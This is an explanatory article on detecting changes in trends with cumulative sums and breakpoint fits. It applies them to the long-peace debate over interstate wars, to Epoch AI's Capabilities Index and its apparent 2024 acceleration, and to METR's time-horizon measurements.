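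A straight line fitted to eighteen points gives sixteen prediction errors. At the 5% level, the limits on their running total start at 3.8 on either side of zero and widen to 11.4. By the end, the total has a standard deviation of 4 by chance alone, so the limit is about 2.8 standard deviations from zero. A single check at the end would use 1.96, but the limit has to be wider because the test checks the total at every point. The test has low power against a recent change, because the total has had little time to build up. The fitted line also shifts towards the new points as they join the fit, which makes the later errors smaller.

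### Why running totals of noise look like trends

A running total of pure noise is a random walk, so it wanders even when nothing has changed. If someone tosses a fair coin many times and keeps a tally of heads minus tails, there is about a 50% chance that the tally stays on one side of zero throughout the second half of the tosses. On a chart, this looks like a lasting surplus of heads or tails. Only the size of the total, compared with the spread expected from chance, is evidence of change.

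Fitting the baseline to the whole record misleads in a different way. The differences from an average must add up to zero, so their running total starts at zero, moves away and returns. It often forms an arch whose peak looks like a turning point, even when the record contains none.

Choosing the start date after seeing the data makes a false alarm more likely. If an analyst starts the tally wherever it gives the largest total up to the present, then in a record of pure noise that total will exceed the 5% threshold for the whole record about 10% of the time. It will exceed the lower threshold for the shorter period even more often. People rarely choose a start date in bad faith, but they tend to start counting after a memorable event, and memorable events are usually extreme.

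### Has the world been unusually peaceful since 1945?

The decades after the Second World War, when large wars between states were relatively rare, are known as the long peace. Clauset tested whether this shortfall of wars was too large to be luck in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), and described the work again in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019).

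The data come from Correlates of War, an academic database that lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. The wars' sizes roughly follow a power law, under which extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Clauset writes that if Americans' heights followed such a law with the same average as now, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

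In a record like this, a running total of deaths would mostly show whether a world war fell within the period. Clauset therefore counted large wars, which he defined as the largest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. The Second World War had over 600 times that many. The table's count for 1823 to 1913 is derived from his other figures.

| Period | Large wars begun | Average interval |
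|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | about 10 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

From 1823 to 1939, a large war began every 6.2 years on average. At that rate, 10.4 would have begun in the next 64 years, but 5 did, leaving a cumulative deficit of 5.4. This deficit is 1.7 times the spread expected from chance, or about 1.5 times after allowing for error in the baseline.

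But a tally from 1940 begins right after the most violent quarter-century in the record. Starting in 1914 instead gives 15 large wars in 90 years, compared with 9 in the previous 91, which is an excess rather than a deficit.

Clauset handled this problem by simulation. His main model is stationary, meaning the process that generates wars never changes. It keeps the 95 real start dates and gives each war a size drawn at random from the 95 recorded sizes. About 62% of the simulated histories contain a lull at least as long and as peaceful as the one since 1940, and about 11% contain a cluster as violent as 1914–1939.

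People noticed the real lull only after it had happened, so a lull anywhere in a simulated history counts. The case would be stronger if someone had named 1940 in advance. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random across the 181 years, five or fewer would have come after 1939 about 10% of the time. That is suggestive, but it still doesn't meet the usual 5% threshold.

Clauset then ran the simulations beyond 2003 and assumed that, in the real world, a large war would keep starting every 12.8 years. The assumed total fell below 95% of the simulated totals only after about another 100 years, and the 2018 paper gives a range of 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. The wait is long because large wars are rare. Over the whole record, one began every 7.5 years, so slowing to one every 12.8 years adds only about half a war to the deficit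 each decade.

Clauset acknowledges that the small number of large wars reduces the power of any test. He concludes that the risk of large wars may have changed, but not dramatically. The change could still be substantial, because the rate after 1939 was about half the earlier rate and his test cannot rule out that the halving was real. Yirka (2018), in *A statistical look at the probability of future major wars*, reported that there was "nothing special" about the current peace, but failing to detect a change does not show that there was none. Clauset told Nautilus that a model with information about who fought, where and why might shorten the wait.

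### Why other researchers found a change

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the sizes of all 95 wars in the same database, instead of counting only the largest. They found evidence of a change, most likely in 1950, the year the Korean War began. Cunen's doctoral thesis, *Wars and Whales* (2018), includes an earlier version of the study and explains the method. For each possible date, the researchers fitted one distribution of sizes to the wars before it and another to the wars after it, then compared how well each pair fitted. They also estimated how much the 75th percentile of war size had changed. The change was statistically significant, but its date was very uncertain. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

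Cunen warns that the method assumes a change exists, so it returns a date even when the record contains no change. She recommends using it only when there is good reason to expect exactly one change, and always estimating the size of that change. She describes the result on wars as a form of "hypothesis generation".

Hjort had already replied to Clauset in a 2018 post for the University of Oslo. His analysis shows how much searching for the date of a change can exaggerate the evidence for it. Hjort took the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths, the range where the power law fits, and found that earlier and later wars differed most when split at February 1965, early in the Vietnam War. Under the power laws he fitted, about 35% of wars before that date would be more than ten times the minimum size, compared with about 12% afterwards. A simple before-and-after test gave p = 0.007, meaning that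 chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 0.7% of the time. But that figure is valid only for a date chosen in advance, and Hjort chose his by searching the data.

Hjort also calculated a running total that allows for the search. For this model, it adds up how far each war's size, on a logarithmic scale, falls below or above the average. The total also peaked in 1965, but the peak was too small to reject the hypothesis of no change. His averages imply a peak of about 0.85, whereas chance alone would produce one above 1.36 one time in twenty. A version weighted to pick up a change of this kind gave p = 0.06. His evidence from the largest wars alone is therefore much weaker than 0.007 suggests and fairly close to Clauset's.

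The two studies still disagree mainly for two reasons. First, Clauset's test records only whether each war was large, and just 24 were, while Nygård and colleagues use the exact size of every war. Michael Spagat points out in The Dupuy Institute's slides, *The Decline of Conventional War* (2023), that a high size threshold leaves so few wars that even a substantial fall in their rate would probably go undetected. Second, the studies test different things. Wars can become smaller on average without a detectable fall in the number of very large ones. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015), which also looked at the extremes, found no trend in the time between the deadliest conflicts.

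The Correlates of War list may hide a decline in war. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, object that it includes early wars only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and it leaves out the American Civil War. It also begins just after the Napoleonic Wars. These omissions make the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was, which lowers the baseline. Using Project Mars, a database of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, Spagat and colleagues found a dramatic fall in the rate of new wars after 1950. Their evidence remained strong for wars above the median size.

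They chose 1950 partly because earlier studies of overlapping data had pointed to it, so the date is not fully independent. They also justify it on historical grounds, arguing that the Korean War showed the great powers how dangerous it was to try to overturn each other's positions by force. Their result makes a decline in conventional war more likely than Clauset's study alone suggests. It is weaker evidence about wars on the scale of the world wars, which are too rare for any of these methods.

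### Months ahead of trend

Counting events and scoring AI models call for different sums. Each year's wars are new, so it makes sense to add up yearly shortfalls. A capability score already contains all the progress made so far. In the made-up index from the first section, the 8-point jump produced a cumulative excess of 24 after a year only because the same 8 points counted at three readings. For capability, the latest gap between the score and the baseline is easier to interpret, and dividing it by the baseline slope turns it into time:

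time ahead of trend = gap above the line ÷ baseline rate of progress

A model 6 points above a line that rises 15 points a year is 0.4 years ahead of trend, or about five months. For time horizons, the lead is the number of extra doublings multiplied by the baseline doubling time. A model with twice the expected horizon is seven months ahead of a trend that doubles every seven months.

After a level shift, the lead over the old trend stays constant, so the 8-point jump keeps the made-up index 6.4 months ahead. After a slope change, the lead keeps growing. If progress doubles its pace, for example, the index gains a month on the old trend every month.

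Converting points to months makes a gap easier to understand but no more certain. A 3-point margin of error in a model's score becomes a 2.4-month margin in its lead. If chance movements add up to 4 points over a year, as in the previous section's random walk, the lead will typically drift by about three months in that time even if the underlying pace doesn't change. A five-month lead after one year would then be only 1.5 times that typical drift.

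The lead also depends heavily on the baseline. A 6-point gap equals six and a half months of progress at 11 points a year but two years at 3 points a year, the rates of the two early ECI baselines from the first section.

### Jumps worth a century of progress

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, used the same conversion to look for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It extended each technology's earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, then calculated how many years of progress at the old rate a new invention had delivered at once. Nuclear weapons delivered about 6,000 years of such progress in explosive power per unit of weight, according to a statement from AI Impacts in Discover.

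*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 technological trends. Ten events were large and robust discontinuities, each clearly delivering more than a century of progress at the earlier rate on at least one measure. Another five were robust but worth between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 departed from the earlier trend in smaller or less certain ways. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last revised 2020) combines these last two groups into 53 smaller or less robust cases.

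The study establishes that very large jumps happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often. AI Impacts searched specifically for abrupt progress and, according to Discover, offered the public between $50 and $500 for examples. Ten events in 37 trends is therefore probably a higher rate than a random sample of technologies would give. Events also don't match trends one to one, since one invention can produce a jump on several measures and one trend can contain several jumps.

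A jump is also worth more years when earlier progress was slow. The 6,000 years for nuclear weapons reflect both the power of the bomb and how little explosives had improved over the preceding centuries. AI has been improving quickly, so a jump has to be large to be worth many years. At 15 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 150 points on the ECI, while the frontier rose only 36 points from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. A lasting doubling of the pace would put AI ten years ahead of its old trend after ten years, and it could do so without ever producing a jump that AI Impacts would count.

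## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the acceleration of 2024

The top scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have risen about twice as fast since 2024 as they did before, which may be a lasting change in pace. Epoch AI has tested this change in several ways, but how much the tests can establish depends partly on how the index combines results from different benchmarks into a single series.

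### One scale from overlapping tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Their statistical model gives each AI model one number, its ability C, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α · (C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a percentage. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast scores climb as ability passes that point. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar ability well, but soon after models reach it they all score close to 100%.

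A small example shows how this links models that never took the same test. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1. Model A takes only the easy benchmark and scores 73%, which the logistic curve converts to an ability 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty. Model B, the only model to take both, scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts it 2 units above that benchmark's difficulty, and 27% on the hard one, which puts it 1 unit below. The hard benchmark must therefore be 3 units harder. Model C takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, so its ability is 4 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 3 units above model A's ability.

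Real results are never this consistent, so Ho and colleagues estimate the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about seven scores per model, and excluded models with results on fewer than four benchmarks.

The scores alone don't determine the scale, because predictions stay the same if 10 is added to every ability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and every slope is halved. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. These models score 130 and 150 on the public index, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points. The paper estimates frontier progress at 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI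 points a year.

Giving each model a single number is a simplification, but that number predicts individual results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation on average. The errors follow a pattern, with Claude models scoring higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and lower on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken.

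### Planting an acceleration to see whether the method finds it

Ho and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data with a known change of pace, because nobody knows for certain when real AI progress changed pace. In a typical run, they generated 600 models over ten years, whose abilities rose steadily until 2027 and faster afterwards. They added random noise, simulated testing each model on a quarter of 30 benchmarks, and kept only scores between 5% and 95%. They then estimated the abilities from these scores and fitted a line with one bend to the frontier, estimating the date of the bend from the data. They flagged an acceleration if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set factor.

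With ordinary noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when every new model accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the ordinary level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

The method also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of the histories in which nothing had changed, and the rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. An alarm is therefore weak evidence. Even if the method caught every real doubling, an alarm would multiply the odds of a doubling by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a prior probability of 10% to about 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study. A plain-language article from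 Epoch AI gives the two-to-three-month figure without the false alarm rate, which makes the method sound much more dependable than it is.

This explains why the simulated detector seems so much faster than the tests described earlier, which needed half a year of releases for a good chance of confirming a doubling. Those tests allow a 5% false alarm rate, and the simulated detector is faster because it allows many more false alarms. The simulated data also make detection easier. When all the models accelerate together, they all lie close to the frontier trend, with about five new ones a month, whereas most real releases are smaller or cheaper models far below the frontier.

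In the simulations, a fourfold acceleration surprisingly took almost as long to detect as a doubling, and an eightfold one was detected no faster than a fourfold one. One possible reason is that noise triggers many of the alarms regardless of the true change. The paper's main text lists accelerations of two, four and eight times, but its appendix lists 2.5 and five, so it is unclear which runs produced the published figures.

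On the real benchmark data, the same procedure found that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The new rate was 1.95 times the old one, just below the threshold of 2, so the procedure did not flag the best-known acceleration in the record.

### The bend of April 2024

Epoch AI examined the same change more closely using data up to December 2025. To get a longer baseline, the analysts extended the index back to December 2021, for a total of 149 models, 17 of which had set a record. They fitted a line with one bend to these 17 points, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the data. The date with the smallest total squared error was 8 April 2024. Progress was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

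The bent line scored 47.0 on BIC, a measure of fit that penalises complexity, against 50.4 for a single straight line (lower is better). Epoch AI translates this into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the data are about 5.7 times as probable under the bent line as under the straight one. These figures imply that the bend removed about 41% of the squared distance between the points and the line. With 17 points, it had to remove about 28% for the bent line to score better on BIC.

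They also imply that the change in slope was about 3.15 times its standard error. The threshold would be about 2 if the date had been chosen in advance, but Epoch AI searched for the date over the middle 80% of the record, which calls for a higher one. Andrews' thresholds for searching the middle 70% and 90% are 2.95 and 3.12. Those values are only a rough guide for a trend through record-setting models, but they suggest that the change in slope narrowly passes the usual 5% test.

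To measure the uncertainty, the analysts repeatedly drew random samples from the data and refitted the line to each. The table gives the ranges containing the middle 90% of the results.

| | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the bend (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after the bend (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

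Progress almost certainly got faster, but the data are consistent with anything from a modest speedup to a tripling of the pace. Epoch AI cautions against relying on scores from before 2023, which are based on sparse data. For example, the 90% interval for Megatron-Turing NLG, a large model from January 2022, runs from 94 to 127. Even at the later, faster pace, the frontier would take more than two years to rise those 33 points. However, Epoch AI found that leaving out the early models did not substantially change its conclusions.

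Analysts usually credit the acceleration to reasoning models, but the first of these came out on 12 September 2024, more than three weeks after the date range ends. The method may explain the mismatch, because the fitted line can change slope but cannot jump. If reasoning models brought a sudden gain as well as a faster pace, the line has to steepen early to reach the higher level in time. In a rough check using Epoch AI's later data, separate lines through the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models are about 4.7 points apart in September 2024 and, when extended backwards, cross in early February 2024. A sudden gain in September could therefore appear in the fit as a faster pace beginning in the spring.

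### Eight curves and four measures

The comparison of a straight line with a bent line left out many other shapes, including a curve that steepens gradually. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight shapes, listed here from slowest to fastest implied growth. In the formulas, y is the measure of capability and t is the number of years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula or rule | What happens to the pace |
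|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for non-reasoning models, another for reasoning models | Can jump and change at the switch |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with one breakpoint if BIC prefers it | Can change once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
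| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

The analysts fitted these curves to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two measures they built themselves. They built one from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning tasks that models solve by writing code.

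A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so they judged each curve by its predictions. In expanding-window cross-validation, the analyst fits a curve to the early part of the record, predicts the later scores, adds one more observation to the early part, and repeats. This can expose a curve with the wrong shape. The made-up index from the first section had readings of 85, 90, 95 and 100 up to the breakpoint, then 110, 120 and 130. A straight line fitted to the first four readings predicts 105 for the fifth, which is 5 too low. Refitted to the first five, it predicts 114 for the sixth, which is 6 too low. A line with a bend at the breakpoint makes the same error on the fifth reading but predicts the sixth exactly.

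For the ECI, the predictions began in June 2024. Epoch AI calculated the typical error for the next model and for all models within three, six, nine and twelve months. It decided beforehand that the six-month horizon would be the main test, which matters because an analyst who picks the horizon afterwards can often find one that favours a preferred curve. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One version included only models that set a record, and another included only the main numbered releases of three large developers. The other two filled in a value for every day, so that a burst of releases would not count as faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

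Three of the four measures accelerated, and separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted them best. Those trends showed a one-time jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of non-reasoning models. For the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted scores best. The analysts suggest that developers had not trained their models for its conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. The analysts also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so their test had little power to detect an acceleration.

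Unlike the other curves, the split can represent both a level shift and a slope change. The smooth curves can fit a sudden gain only by steepening everywhere, and they then tend to miss the scores that follow. The split also doesn't require estimating a break date, since each model is assigned to a line by its type. But the category, like the date of September 2024, is not fully independent of the data, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the label is imprecise. Within a few months, developers began training models to reason at length, used much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and let models use more computation for each answer.

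Non-reasoning models also did not progress at a single steady rate. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, their scores were flat for a period after GPT-4, then rose 11 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. Non-reasoning models therefore sped up too, unless GPT-4's score is too high, which is possible given its wide margin of error. Reasoning models progressed only about a quarter faster than non-reasoning models did in that year, and the rest of the difference between the two groups comes from the earlier flat period.

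### Why the growth law stays open

The split made the best predictions on the three accelerating measures, but several of the steepening curves came close. The analysts left out one observation at a time (or, for the daily data, one block of 10%) and recalculated the errors. They counted a curve as still plausible if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. This standard is lenient, because one trial is enough to reach 5% in a series of twenty points or fewer. Epoch AI describes the method as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

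For any one measure, several curves remained plausible, and Epoch AI concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate. A simple calculation shows why. A quadratic that passes through the scores of GPT-4, o1 (OpenAI's reasoning model of December 2024) and Claude Fable 5 is rising at about 15 points a year by June 2026. A year later, it would be only about 2.5 points above a straight line that continued from Claude Fable 5 at 14 points a year. The 90% interval for a top model extends about 3 points either way, so one new score could not distinguish the quadratic from the line. After two years the gap would be more than 7 points. The two curves are nearly the same in the past and over the next year, even though only the quadratic keeps accelerating.

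This limits what "acceleration" can mean here. All the surviving curves show faster progress after 2024 than before, but they differ on whether it is still getting faster, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

### The record since then

Epoch AI repeated the analysis with data from 1 September 2026. The frontier of reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A straight line fit the reasoning frontier well.

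The earlier estimates were also accurate as forecasts. Extrapolating from GPT-5's score of 150 at Ho and colleagues' rate of about 13 points a year, which they estimated from models released up to November 2025, gives a frontier score of about 161 in June 2026. Epoch AI's December rate of 15.5 gives about 163. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, so the public index showed no sign of a second acceleration in the first half of 2026.

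Over the summer the frontier fell slightly behind the trend. On 1 September the trend line was at about 165, but no model in the data had scored higher than Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both from July, scored 161.1 and 161.6. The frontier was 2.7 points below the trend, or a little over two months of progress, which was still within the range where Epoch AI expects nine out of ten new records to fall.

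Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reportedly scored 174 in November 2026, which data from September cannot confirm. If the score is right, the frontier was then 6 points, or about five months, ahead of Epoch AI's trend projection of 168.0 for 12 November. The rise from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 would be equivalent to 27 points a year.

That result would be striking but would not show that the trend had changed. The upper end of Epoch AI's 90% range is 174.05 on 12 November, almost exactly the reported score, and about one record in twenty would land above that limit even on an unchanged trend. One score is also not enough to distinguish a one-time jump from a faster pace, and the annual rate of 27 points comes from two models, each with a wide margin of error. Another two or three frontier releases near or above 174 would be much stronger evidence of a change. At the old pace, the trend line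 would reach 174 around April 2027, so a frontier still at that score then would no longer be ahead of the trend.

### Past scores that keep moving

Another weakness of the comparison with 174 is that the line and the score would come from different editions of the index. Epoch AI re-estimates all the scores together as new results arrive. A new model's results can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, which changes the estimated ability of every older model tested on it. The table compares the edition used for the December 2025 analysis with the September 2026 edition. They differ partly because the earlier edition included models from before 2023.

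| Model | December 2025 edition | September 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 | 122.6 | +3.4 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 150.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the first edition but slightly behind it in the second, so the refit changed which models count as record-setters as well as their scores.

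GPT-4's estimate moved by less than half a point, but many baselines start with GPT-4, so even a small change matters. Converted to ECI points, Ho and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4 is about 125.0. The pace from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released fifteen months later, is 3.9 points a year in their edition, 3.3 in the December 2025 edition and 3.0 in the September 2026 edition. The ratio of a later pace of 14 points a year to this pace rises from 3.6 to 4.2 to 4.7 only because the estimates changed.

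The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are fixed because they anchor the scale. The two models came out about fourteen months apart, so every edition of the index shows an average pace of 17.7 points a year between them. If new data suggested that the gap in capability between them was 5% smaller than previously estimated, their scores would stay the same, but every other gap on the scale would grow by about 5%, and progress in 2026 would look faster in points.

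An analyst can avoid most of these problems by taking every score from one edition, refitting the baseline whenever the index changes, and reporting how much the slope ratio moves. A longer baseline with many models also helps, because no single estimate then affects the fit much.

### Does the bend depend on the scale?

Some critics doubt that the index can measure a rate of progress. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the index can rank models but cannot measure how far apart they are in any deeper sense. One degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that going from 130 to 140 on the ECI is the same amount of improvement as going from 150 to 160.

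The logistic curve creates the spacing between scores. It treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as one unit of ability and a rise from 27% to 88% as three. Another curve would space the models differently. The algebra shows how much freedom this leaves. Give every ability and difficulty a new label, K = e^C. Then

score = σ(α · (ln K(model) − ln K(benchmark)))

predicts exactly the same benchmark results as before, so no result can favour one set of labels over the other. But a steady rise in C becomes an exponential rise in K. Time horizons provide a real example. Ho and colleagues found that a model's horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), a formula that accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A rise of 0.55 units a year is a straight line on their scale, and the same progress multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 every year.

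Changing the scale can also remove a bend in the trend. The frontier reached about 127 points in April 2024, and its pace nearly doubled from then on. If every point below 127 counted as 1.85 points, the trend line would be straight.

In practice, reasonable choices of curve give similar results. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted benchmark scores about equally well. Lewis accepts that the choice of curve mostly affects small gaps between models, not the broad picture. A scale could remove the 2024 bend only if its spacing changed at just the level the frontier reached that spring, and that change would need a justification other than making the trend straight. Gentle curvature depends more on the choice of scale, because mild stretching can turn a line into a quadratic, which is another reason not to settle on a particular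 growth law.

Some comparisons of speed hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. In the September 2026 data, OpenAI took eight and a half months to go from 150 points (GPT-5) to 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro), while Anthropic took six and a half months to go from 150 (Claude Opus 4.5) to 162.5 (Claude Fable 5). Anthropic would be about two months faster over this stretch on any such scale, although errors in the scores could account for a difference of that size. Any claim that progress accelerated over time, however, depends on accepting the index's spacing, because the frontier covered different stretches of the scale before and after 2024.

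Lewis prefers measures that have their own units, such as revenue. These avoid the spacing problem, but they also depend on prices, marketing and the speed of adoption, and they tend to lag behind the models' abilities. The index remains useful for the narrower question of whether benchmark results are improving faster than the index's past trend would predict.

### One artefact in two records?

METR's time horizons also appear to have sped up in 2024, by about 40% in Epoch AI's analysis. Lewis suggests that the same measurement flaw could have produced both apparent accelerations, in which case one would not independently confirm the other.

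Lewis's argument about the ECI starts from the many new benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onwards. Most of them tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. When a larger share of the tests rewards one skill, the single ability score reflects that skill more, and models that are strong in it climb faster than they would have on the old mix. Lewis found that the slopes of benchmarks from 2024 onwards were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones, so the newer benchmarks separated models more sharply. Without the fitting penalty that pulls slopes towards zero, the ratio was about 2.

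METR's tasks also fall mostly into two groups. About a quarter are very short, single-step actions, and most of the rest are longer projects from another collection. Small differences in reliability matter more on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps in a row about 35% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time does so about 60% of the time. As the best models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, steady improvement could have started to look faster. Lewis notes that the bend in METR's record comes at about this point.

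The WeirdML result fits Lewis's account, since that index uses a single benchmark throughout and showed no bend. But Epoch AI's explanation about training, or a simple lack of data, would explain the result equally well. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. Steeper slopes would also appear if the new benchmarks really were sharper and the statistical model had correctly allowed for this, as it is designed to do. Old benchmarks can look less sharp just because recent models all score near their ceiling. Lewis did not refit the index on earlier and later benchmarks separately, and he expects that doing so would leave too little data to settle the matter.

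Epoch AI's mathematics index addresses part of the objection. It covers only one subject, so a shift from general knowledge towards mathematics and coding cannot explain its acceleration. But Lewis points out that only one of its main benchmarks is older than 2024, and that its slope is 30 to 40% lower than those of the newer benchmarks. A change in how sharply the questions separate models could therefore still explain the acceleration.

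Ho and colleagues tested a related worry, that developers train for the benchmarks they advertise. Among benchmarks from 2024 onwards, they compared nine for which a leading developer had published scores with ten for which none had. Models' estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the advertised ones, equivalent to between two and three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large (average p = 0.22), so the gap could easily be chance. This is some reassurance against large-scale gaming of particular tests. It is little help in interpreting the bend, because the comparison measures a gap in level among recent benchmarks, and training for a skill can raise scores on advertised and unadvertised tests alike. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, the estimated pace stayed close to 0.55 units a year. However, random removal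 keeps the mix of subjects roughly the same, so it could not have revealed the shift that Lewis describes.

Developers' choice of training tasks could also explain why the two records agree, even if the measurements are sound. Epoch AI points out that its three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, and developers have deliberately worked on them. Models may therefore have improved faster at checkable tasks, while their progress in areas such as judgement or good writing sped up less or not at all. In that case the acceleration is real but narrower than a general acceleration in AI capabilities. It would still matter a great deal for AI research, much of which is programming.

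Together, the two records are therefore weaker evidence than two independent ones would be. They show that models began to improve faster around 2024 at the kinds of work these tests contain, though part of the measured change may come from the tests. A long-running measure of tasks that computers can't easily check would help most, and Epoch AI says it would like to add benchmarks outside programming and mathematics. The period since September 2024 is the safer baseline for judging 2026. The tests and models differ less within that period than across the 2024 bend, and the public frontier had followed a straight line from then up to September 2026.

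## METR's time horizons and the limits of a saturating test

METR's time horizons are the other long public record of AI capability. They are measured in hours of human work, which has a meaning outside the test, unlike the ECI's arbitrary scale. But by 2026 the best models could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, so the estimates were least precise for the newest models, which are the ones that would show a departure from the trend.

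### From task results to a horizon

METR fits this curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and σ is the same logistic function that the ECI uses. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% gives

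80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

With a 50% horizon (h) of 12 hours and a slope (β) of 0.6, which roughly reproduces METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. With the same h and a β of 1, it would be 3 hours. The 80% horizon is therefore calculated from h and β, not measured separately. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original horizon paper, points out in a post for METR that a model can get better at hard tasks and end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the curve has only these two adjustable numbers.

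METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. The test has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. METR gives each task in a large family less weight, so a family of sixteen counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR computes the confidence intervals with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the test, so that some appear twice and others not at all, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve to each random version of the test and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval. The interval shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty. When METR first reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that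 he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

### One record, several doubling times

METR's doubling time depends on when the baseline starts and which edition of the test is used. The table compares the first edition with the January 2026 edition, which added longer tasks. The last column projects GPT-5's horizon, about 3 hours in August 2025, six months ahead at each rate.

| Models released since | Edition | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon predicted for February 2026 |
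|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | First | about 7 months | 3.3 times | 5.4 hours |
| 2019 | January 2026, with the oldest models carried over | 196 days | 3.6 times | 5.7 hours |
| 2023 | January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 7.9 hours |
| 2024 | First | 109 days | 10 times | 9.5 hours |
| 2024 | January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times | 12.4 hours |

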